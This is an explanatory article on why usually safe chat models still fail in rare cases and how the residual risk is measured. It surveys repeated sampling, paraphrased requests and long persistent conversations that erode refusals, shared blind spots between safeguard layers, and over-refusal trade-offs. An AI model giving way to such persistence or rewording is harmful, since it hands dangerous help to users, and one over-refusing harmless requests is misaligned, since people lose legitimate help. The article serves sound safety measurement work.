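# Why deployed language models still fail in rare cases, and how the remaining risk is measured

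## What a rare-case failure is and how it is counted

Hundreds of millions of people use chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are language models that companies train to hold conversations. The companies also train them to behave safely, for example by declining requests for dangerous instructions or directing a person who mentions suicide to a crisis line. A rare-case failure is a response that violates this intended behavior, given by a model that follows it in nearly all conversations.

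Such failures matter because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A model that answered 99.9% of a billion daily queries acceptably would still answer a million badly every day. It helps to convert safety scores into failure rates, meaning failures divided by a stated unit. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported harmless-response rates of 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on test requests that violate its usage policy. The score rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, but the failure rate more than halved, from 2.73% of requests to 1.24%, or about one in 80.

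### Why the same message can get different replies

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete, so an unlucky early draw can change the rest of the reply. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

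A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally a different token.

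To measure how much safety decisions vary, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A language model acting as an automated grader sorted the replies into refusals, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of reply. Some of this variation came from the grading. For one model, the share was 32% with one grader and 27% with another. The instability was worst where the rule is unclear. Almost nine in ten copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's threshold, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

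### The usual safeguards

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent or limit a harmful response. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists those in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and steer people toward help. Separate models called classifiers flag messages or responses as risky, and ChatGPT automatically blocks responses that they identify as going against the safety training. Some product features are also safeguards, such as a reminder to take a break during a very long session. Human review covers the least. As of August 2025, a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

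Other developers arrange these layers differently. On claude.ai, Anthropic puts safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation. In 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with these instructions than without them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage classifier in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A fast stage aims for high recall, the share of truly risky messages that it flags. A slower stage then checks the flagged messages and aims for high precision, the share of the messages it confirms as risky that truly are. If the slower stage confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

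Every layer misses something. The risk that remains after all of them is the residual risk.

Developers could lower it by making a model more cautious, but this can cause over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request or answering it too cautiously. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 suicide-related questions to Ash and to three GPT-5 models, 100 times each. When clinicians had rated a question as very low risk, the GPT-5 models always answered it directly, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. A test that counted only harmful answers would not detect this. Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

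### Unusual inputs and unlikely outputs

A failure can be rare because the input is unusual. For example, a user might write in a way that the training hardly covered, and the model responds badly to that kind of message most of the time. A failure can also be rare because the output is unlikely. In this case the message is ordinary and nearly all possible answers are fine, but the model happens to produce a bad one. Angell and colleagues argue that most safety tests explore only the inputs, since they try many prompts but sample only one or a few answers to each.

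Researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to trick them, and drew 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and even rare grading mistakes add up over so many draws. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would, on its own, mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this grader made fewer mistakes than that, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution.

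Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input as the chance that a single sampled answer from the model to that input shows the unwanted behavior.

Suppose two models each fail on one message in 100,000. Model A always fails on one kind of message, which makes up one in 100,000 of those it receives, and never on any other. Model B has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 on every message. The two models need different remedies. Model A's developer can search for the bad inputs and train on them, but until then a user who sends the same message again gets another bad answer. Searching doesn't help with Model B, because it is equally likely to fail on every message, but asking again nearly always works. Jones and colleagues also define a behavior frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability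 exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, the behavior frequency is 1 in 100,000 for Model A and zero for Model B. Real models fall in between, although Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

### An invented day of conversations

Suppose a chat service handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in 1,000 is difficult, for example because the user is in crisis. (These numbers are invented.) That one in 1,000 is the prevalence, meaning the share of messages, conversations or users that involve a given kind of risk, whether or not the model responds well. Suppose also that, after all the safeguards act, the service mishandles one in 100 of the difficult conversations and none of the others.

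Suppose a company's model has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100,000 are difficult, and it fails in 1,000 of the difficult ones. The failure rate across all conversations is 1 in 100,000, so the company could truthfully report that 99.999% go well. But the failure rate is 1% in the difficult conversations, which involve the people who most need a good answer.

The overall failure rate is the prevalence of difficult conversations multiplied by the failure rate in those conversations, so it can change while the model stays the same. If twice as many people in crisis wrote in, failures would double to 2,000 a day.

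A random test of 10,000 conversations from this service would probably miss the problem, since the expected number of failures is 0.1 and about nine such tests in ten would find none. Developers therefore also use hard-case test sets, which contain conversations chosen because models are likely to fail on them. Scores on these sets do not describe average use, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) notes about its own results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested another approach at OpenAI, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replay earlier real conversations up to a point and let a new model write the next response, to predict its failure rate.

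Low prevalence also lowers a classifier's precision. A classifier that flags 90% of the difficult conversations and wrongly flags just 1% of the ordinary ones would flag 90,000 difficult conversations and 999,000 ordinary ones each day. Its recall would be 90%, but its precision would be about 8%. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The many false positives also help explain why human review covers so little, since reviewers would have to read over a million conversations a day to check everything this classifier flagged.

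### Responses, conversations and users

The rate for the same failures depends on the unit counted. If each conversation in the example contains ten responses, and each failure is a single bad response, then 1,000 failures a day is one in a million responses. In 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found three mentions of self-injury that did not trigger a crisis intervention. Those three were 0.015% of all conversations, but 0.38% of the sessions that an automated grader had flagged. (Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.) Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000, and their graders label only the final response in each conversation. Prevalence also depends on the unit. OpenAI's 2025 estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages.

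The gap between the failure rate per response and the rate per conversation widens as conversations get longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the standard calculation, in which a model that succeeds at each step independently with probability *p* succeeds at all *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. If the failure rate is 0.1% per response, the chance of no failures in 100 responses is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of conversations of that length contain at least one failure.

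Jones and colleagues use a more general version, in which each input can have its own elicitation probability. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure over a given number of inputs:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the elicitation probability of the first input, and so on up to the *n*th. If the individual probabilities do not shrink toward zero, the result approaches 1 as the inputs accumulate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this by saying that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties. This is a long-run result, and the chance over a single day can be well below 1. With a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the average is one harmful output per day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%,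 because some days have more than one and others have none. Angell and colleagues, who give this example, approximate that chance as 1.

The 9.5% figure also assumes that failures are independent, and within a conversation they usually are not. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, and edited the history to include more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the models were to make another, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided the problem. There are signs of something similar in conversation, although adding numbers is very different from talking to someone in distress. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues (2025) in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. OpenAI has acknowledged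 that parts of its safety training may degrade over a long exchange, so ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The user's circumstances also carry over from one message to the next, so a model that misreads the situation once has a good chance of misreading it again.

Suppose 100 conversations of 100 responses each contain ten bad responses in total, so the failure rate per response is again 0.1%. If the ten bad responses fall in ten different conversations, 10% of conversations contain a failure. If they all fall in the same one, only 1% do, but one person receives all ten. For a fixed average rate, clustering therefore means that fewer people encounter a failure, but those who do receive more bad responses. If the rate climbs as conversations go on, however, a 0.1% rate measured on short exchanges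 will underestimate the failures in long ones.

### Failures and harms

A failure here means a breach of the intended behavior, whether or not it causes harm. For example, the automated graders in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) check responses against the company's written policy, but they cannot check what a person would have done after reading a response.

Many failures hurt nobody. A novelist might receive a detail that the rules forbid and use it only in a chapter, or a person in crisis might get a clumsy reply with no hotline number and call a friend anyway. We can't tell from the invented example how many of the 1,000 daily failures end in injury. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the plaintiff starts from a harm and traces it back to the conversations.

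A response that follows the rules can also lead to harm. OpenAI describes a user who has not slept for two nights and tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT in August 2025 might not have recognized the danger and could have subtly reinforced the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The early safeguards had focused on acute self-harm, so such a reply may well have broken no rule. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Changes like this can raise a reported failure rate simply because the developer has started to count something new.

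Even with written rules, people disagree about individual cases. Anthropic notes that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are often ambiguous, and that the appropriate response is not always clear. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. A different panel of clinicians could therefore review the same difficult conversations and find a failure rate well above or below 1%.

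## Theoretical reasons why training does not remove every failure

Even when clinicians agree on the right response, training may not make a model give it every time. There are four main theoretical explanations. Sampling gives every possible reply some probability, rare failures seldom come up in training, people with opposite needs can write the same words, and several safeguards can miss the same conversation. These arguments explain why failures persist, but we can't tell from them how common the failures will be.

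### Every reply keeps some probability

A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Here *z*ₖ is the score of token *k*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. A model that samples from all its tokens can therefore produce any text of finite length, however harmful.

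Fine-tuning changes the scores but does not remove this property. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from, called the base model, to preserve its general abilities. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyze the best possible result of such training, which has a known formula:

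new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward / λ) / *Z*

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A finite reward can shrink the probability of a bad reply but never bring it to zero. If the base model answers a certain request harmfully 1% of the time, and harmful answers receive a reward 10λ lower than good ones, then after ideal training the model would answer harmfully about once in 2.2 million samples. With a gap of 20λ, it would do so about once in 48 billion.

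Lowering λ would widen the gap, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that it would also make the reward model's mistakes more damaging, because the language model increasingly learns to produce answers that score well without being good. In their experiments, two common training algorithms also fell well short of the theoretical optimum.

A bad reply can also become much more likely after certain prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score sentences from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good, and describe the model as a mixture of two components:

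*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone writes a prompt. The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components keep producing distinguishable text, with a difference of at least β per sentence (measured by a statistical distance called KL divergence). Then, for any α above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The number of sentences this takes is at most

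(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The proof works because text more typical of the ill-behaved component increases that component's weight, and the increase compounds with every sentence. Making α a thousand times smaller therefore adds only log(1000)/β sentences to the bound. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 for the Llama models they tested, so this adds at most about one and a half sentences. Training could thus make a failure a thousand times rarer for ordinary users while barely lengthening the prompt an attacker needs.

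Some of the assumptions are hard to check. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. They also assume that every sentence has a true behavior score, and their guarantee covers only the model's next sentence. Most importantly for rare-case failures, the theorem shows that a bad prompt exists, but not how often ordinary users write one.

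The theorem also applies however small α is. Wolf and colleagues estimate that α is between 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion. The size of such a number matters a lot in practice. At a billion responses a day, a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 happens 100,000 times a day, while a 1 in a trillion failure happens about once in three years. Both probabilities are nonzero, so telling them apart takes measurement, such as the repeated sampling that Angell and colleagues use.

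Researchers have had the same debate about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that every model will hallucinate on some inputs if the set of possible inputs is infinite, but proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations negligibly rare. This is also only an existence result, and it does not show that anyone could assemble the data.

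### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Software can set the probabilities of some tokens to exactly zero, which makes many texts impossible to generate. Nucleus sampling does this by drawing only from the most probable tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability.

However, the cutoff applies to each token separately. A bad reply of 15 tokens, each with a 50% chance given the tokens before it, would pass at every step, even though the whole reply has a probability of only about 1 in 33,000. Truncation also doesn't help when the bad reply is the likely one. Wolf and colleagues note that their result still holds under nucleus sampling, and even when the model always chooses the most probable token, because the prompt shifts the entire model toward bad behavior. In the experiment described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed when always choosing the most probable token,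 even though nobody was trying to trick it.

### Rare failures give training little to correct

Reinforcement learning corrects the answers that a model produces during training. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per answer, the chance that it never appears in 100,000 sampled answers is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%. A developer would need to sample about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

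Seeing the failure is only useful if the training algorithm can compare it with something better. In a popular algorithm called GRPO, the model answers each prompt several times, and training favors the better answers in the group over the worse ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group teaches when a checker marks each answer simply right or wrong. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the size of the update is proportional to

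√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

This is zero when all the answers agree. If each answer is right with probability *p*, they all agree with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and groups of eight, only about one group in 12,500 would contain both good and bad answers. When a group does contain one failure, the formula gives 0.33, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for an even split. The correction is therefore fairly strong but very rare.

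Bay and Yearick derived this for tasks such as mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Safety training often uses graded scores, so the model could still learn which of eight acceptable replies is best. But it would learn nothing directly about a failure that none of them contains.

The same problem affects a model that fails every time on an unusual kind of message, like Model A in the earlier example. When that kind of message comes up in training, all eight answers are bad, so again there is nothing to compare. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the expected update for an input shrinks toward zero when the model's answers earn nearly equal rewards, even if those rewards are low. They found many such inputs in three of the seven datasets they examined, although their models, GPT-2 and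 T5-base, were small by current standards.

Supervised fine-tuning can get around this, because the developer supplies a good answer instead of waiting for the model to produce one. On some datasets, Razin and colleagues supplied answers for only 1% of the inputs and still reached 96% of the reward they got by supplying answers for all of them. So a developer who finds the message that Model A answers badly can probably fix the failure with written examples. Examples would help Model B less, because it already answers every kind of message well nearly every time.

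The training signal is also uneven within a reply. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), it concentrates on the first few tokens of a refusal, because the rest follows almost automatically. This suggests that training has less effect on how a reply continues after a bad start.

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes a method that generates low-reward answers during training and then lowers their probability. The method would miss a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly. Ordinary training can also reduce failures that never come up in it, because a model uses the same parameters for every conversation and a correction in one can improve its replies in similar ones. The 37% chance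 that the failure never appears in training is therefore different from the chance that it is never fixed.

### An analogy with facts seen once

A well-known result about hallucinations also concerns things that are rare in training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. They use a statistical estimate known as Good-Turing. The share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the chance that the next observation will be something new. In simplified form, their result is

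hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model must assign some probability to true facts that were missing from its training data. Because it can't distinguish these facts from the far more numerous false alternatives, most of that probability goes to false statements. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

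The Good-Turing estimate also applies to safety, because it does not depend on language models. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 difficult conversations, and 500 of them are each the only example of their kind. About 5% of further difficult conversations from the same population of users should then be of a kind missing from the collection.

The model may still handle that 5% correctly, because it can often apply what it learned from one crisis to another, while an unseen birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala exempt facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, and find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Their bound also describes calibrated models, and fine-tuning tends to make models less calibrated.

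Later work has refined the result. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative when the training data is large enough, unless a further assumption is added. It also derives new lower bounds. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often can't observe, so it studies the relationship qualitatively. Kalai and colleagues extend the original bound to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know." They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and decline the rest.

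A chat model could similarly avoid most harmful answers by declining whenever it is unsure, but it would then also decline many harmless requests.

### The same words from different people

A question about what dose of a medicine is dangerous could come from a novelist, a nurse or a person at risk of suicide. A detailed answer may be right for the first two but dangerous for the third.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training a model to maximize its average helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score at or below a limit *d*. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows rare failures. If a harmful reply scores 1, a harmless one scores 0 and *d* is 0.001, a model can meet the limit with one harmful reply in 1,000, even if all of those replies go to people in crisis. Developers also have to estimate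 the average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method for keeping a model within such limits throughout training, but the method has to infer how close the model is to each limit from noisy yes-or-no judgments.

Suppose 1,000 people send similar ambiguous messages, and 100 of them are in danger. The model rates the risk in each conversation as low, moderate or high, and replies cautiously when the rating is at or above some threshold. The table uses invented numbers to show two cases. In the first, the model sees only the message. In the second, it also has context, such as earlier messages or the answer to a follow-up question.

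| Model is cautious if risk is | Missed danger, message only | Over-refusals, message only | Missed danger, with context | Over-refusals, with context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 20 | 90 | 8 | 30 |
| Moderate or high | 5 | 270 | 2 | 90 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |

When the model sees only the message, lowering the threshold from high to moderate reduces missed cases of danger from 20 to 5 but triples over-refusals. Both change because a lower threshold only adds people to the group that receives a cautious reply, and some of them are in danger while others are not. Context changes the ratings themselves. With the threshold at moderate, it reduces missed cases from 5 to 2 and over-refusals from 270 to 90.

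If two people send the same words and the model knows nothing else about them, training cannot teach it to tell them apart. It can still learn to interpret ambiguous messages better, which has an effect like that of extra information. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of error at once, and better interpretation may be the reason.

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much worse one error is than the other. Of the people the model rates as moderate risk from the message alone, 15 are in danger and 180 are not. Being cautious with this group is worthwhile only if missing one person in danger is more than 12 times as bad as one over-refusal. Danger is rarer in everyday use than in this example, where one person in ten overall is in danger, so protecting each extra person there would mean more over-refusals.

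Kalai and colleagues suggest making a similar choice explicit in tests of factual accuracy. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points at *t* = 0.9. They argue that without a stated threshold, no single model is best unless it is always correct. Safety tests have the same problem, because two developers who weigh the errors differently could choose different rows of the table, and each would count some of the other's replies as failures.

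Besides answering or refusing, a model can give general safety information, mention where to find help, or ask why the person wants to know. These options ease the trade-off but don't remove it, because a person in danger may hide that, and a nurse may resent having to explain herself. The model could also use past conversations as context, but that raises privacy concerns.

### Safeguards that miss the same conversations

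No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers combine several, which is called defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the probability of a safety failure falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion when several independent protections must all fail for it to occur.

How much a classifier reduces failures depends on how its errors overlap with the model's. Suppose a model mishandles 5% of dangerous conversations, and a classifier also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangerous conversations. If the classifier misses exactly the conversations that the model mishandles, both fail in 5%, and the classifier adds nothing. The rate could also be lower than 0.25% if the developer builds the classifier specifically to catch what the model gets wrong.

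Even a small shared blind spot can account for most of the dangerous conversations that two layers miss together. Suppose both layers always miss the same 1% of dangerous conversations, their other errors are independent, and each misses 5% overall. Together they miss about 1.2%, nearly five times the rate for two fully independent layers. A third layer with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 1.0%, and adding more such layers could not bring it below 1%. Three fully independent layers would miss about 0.01%.

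Other industries have long required safety layers to be independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US nuclear regulator, whose definition of defense in depth includes multiple independent and redundant layers. The paper also describes an accident in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the breakup disabled two more, and only the last one held.

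AI safeguards may be especially likely to share weaknesses, because developers often build them from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in software development, where one generative model might write, defend and test the code. A flaw that the model tends to overlook could then pass through all three stages. The paper also cites evidence that errors become more correlated across models as capability increases, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. If the same holds for chat safety, using a more capable model in each safeguard could reduce each one's error rate while making the safeguards less independent. An automated grader with the same weakness would also miss the resulting failures.

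Some conversations are also hard to judge. A message that hints at danger only indirectly may get past the chat model, the classifier and a human reviewer, even if the three have nothing else in common. Safeguards that use different information are less likely to fail together. For example, a reminder to take a break is a weak safeguard, but it depends on the length of the session, so it appears even if the model and the classifier have both misread the user.

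A developer can't use the separate error rates of two layers to calculate how often they fail together. It has to run both layers on the same dangerous conversations and count how many get past both.

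## Experiments on what makes a usually safe model fail

Theory explains why rare failures survive training, but finding what triggers them takes experiments. The most informative experiments keep the model fixed and change one thing, such as the number of times a request is made, its wording, or the length of the conversation. Others compare a model before and after safety training to see which part of a reply the training affects.

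### Asking the same thing again

The simplest variable to change is the number of answers generated per request. The table shows the share of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful answer, for each of the five models in the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues. For the single answer, the model outputs the most probable token at every step.

| Model | Single most-probable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
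|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each percentage is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful, so Llama 3.1 8B could reach 74% even if it refused nearly every time.

When each model answered each request once, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each failed on five requests and Phi-4 failed on three, so they would look about equally safe in an ordinary test. After 10,000 answers, their results differed widely. Drawing more samples can also reverse the order of two models. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when the researchers drew only a few samples, but on more after 1,000 samples per request.

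An invented example shows how this happens. Model C gives harmful answers half the time on 2% of requests, and never on the rest. Model D gives harmful answers one time in 1,000 on 70% of requests, and never on the rest. If a tester draws one answer per request, Model C fails on about 1% of requests and Model D on 0.07%. After about 29 answers per request, each model has failed at least once on roughly 2% of requests. After 10,000, that share is still 2% for Model C but 70% for Model D.

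Which model is safer depends on how many times each user tries. Model C always gives more harmful answers on average, so it is worse when many users each ask once. Model D is worse if a user keeps trying until the model gives a harmful answer, because that user could succeed with far more kinds of request.

### Asking in different words

People also ask for the same thing in different ways. Angell and colleagues had xAI's model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase, using a statistical method for events too rare to count directly.

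Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. For another, Llama 3.1 8B's rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

Angell and colleagues checked this on 100 of the requests by drawing 100 new answers to the original and to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. Because the answers were new, chance errors in the earlier estimates can't explain the increase. But the comparison uses the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording would matter much less. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, although the researchers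 judged them generally equivalent.

A single bad wording can still account for most of the average risk. Suppose the other 24 paraphrases of the request where Llama 3.1 8B reached 28% carried almost no risk. A user who picked one of the 25 at random would get a harmful answer about 1.1% of the time, which is tens of thousands of times the rate for the original wording. A developer who tested only the original, even with thousands of samples, would probably conclude the request was safe.

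### Keeping the conversation going

The repetition and wording experiments used one message and one reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, instead tested three open models in long conversations. Each conversation began with one of two fixed requests, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original request. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

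For short conversations, the researchers generated a full tree of possible exchanges. The model wrote two versions of each reply, the simulated user wrote two responses to each version, and so on up to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this with ten random seeds, which are numbers that determine the software's random draws. The number of branches doubles with every message, which makes this method impractical for long conversations. For those, they sampled 50 single paths under each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 conversations per model and request, each running to the model's 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe.

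| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the safe share fell by about 47 percentage points by the sixth reply and by another 19 over the next 45 replies. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed this entire decline and given all three models a perfect score on the weapons request.

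In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a similar decline in ChatGPT's long conversations. The company was also researching how to maintain safe behavior across conversations, so that the model would still respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicidal intent in one chat and later opened another.

The two accounts agree on the direction, but the situations are very different. OpenAI was writing about a product with several layers of safeguards and about users in distress, while Salmani and Lewis tested models without those layers against a user who never gave up. OpenAI's statement carries some weight because the company can observe real conversations and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But it gave no failure rates, so we can't tell from it how steep the decline was. (Developers have since published some scores for long conversations.)

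Models also become less reliable at ordinary work when a conversation has several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing. The models received each instruction either all at once or in pieces, with at most one new piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored about 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

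The researchers ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate ability from consistency. The score in a model's better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended much more on chance. Setting the temperature to 0 helped little. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, even though reasoning models largely avoided the compounding errors in the running-sum experiment described earlier.

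This experiment measures task performance, not safety, and a model that miscalculates after five turns would not necessarily mishandle a crisis. Researchers also disagree about why performance declines. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the decline to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, rather than to unreliability in the model. The distinction may matter less for safety, since misreading a person's intent is a common way to fail in a difficult conversation.

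### Possible reasons for the decline

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so more conversations would contain at least one failure even if the failure rate per reply stayed constant. If GPT-OSS-20B had kept its initial 10% failure rate on the medical request, independently for each reply, about 47% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply by the sixth. But the sixth reply would be safe 90% of the time, and Salmani and Lewis found that it was safe only 46% of the time. The failure rate per reply therefore rose, so extra chances can't be the whole explanation. But they could fully explain a single case like OpenAI's example, in which ChatGPT first recommends a hotline and much later breaks its rules.

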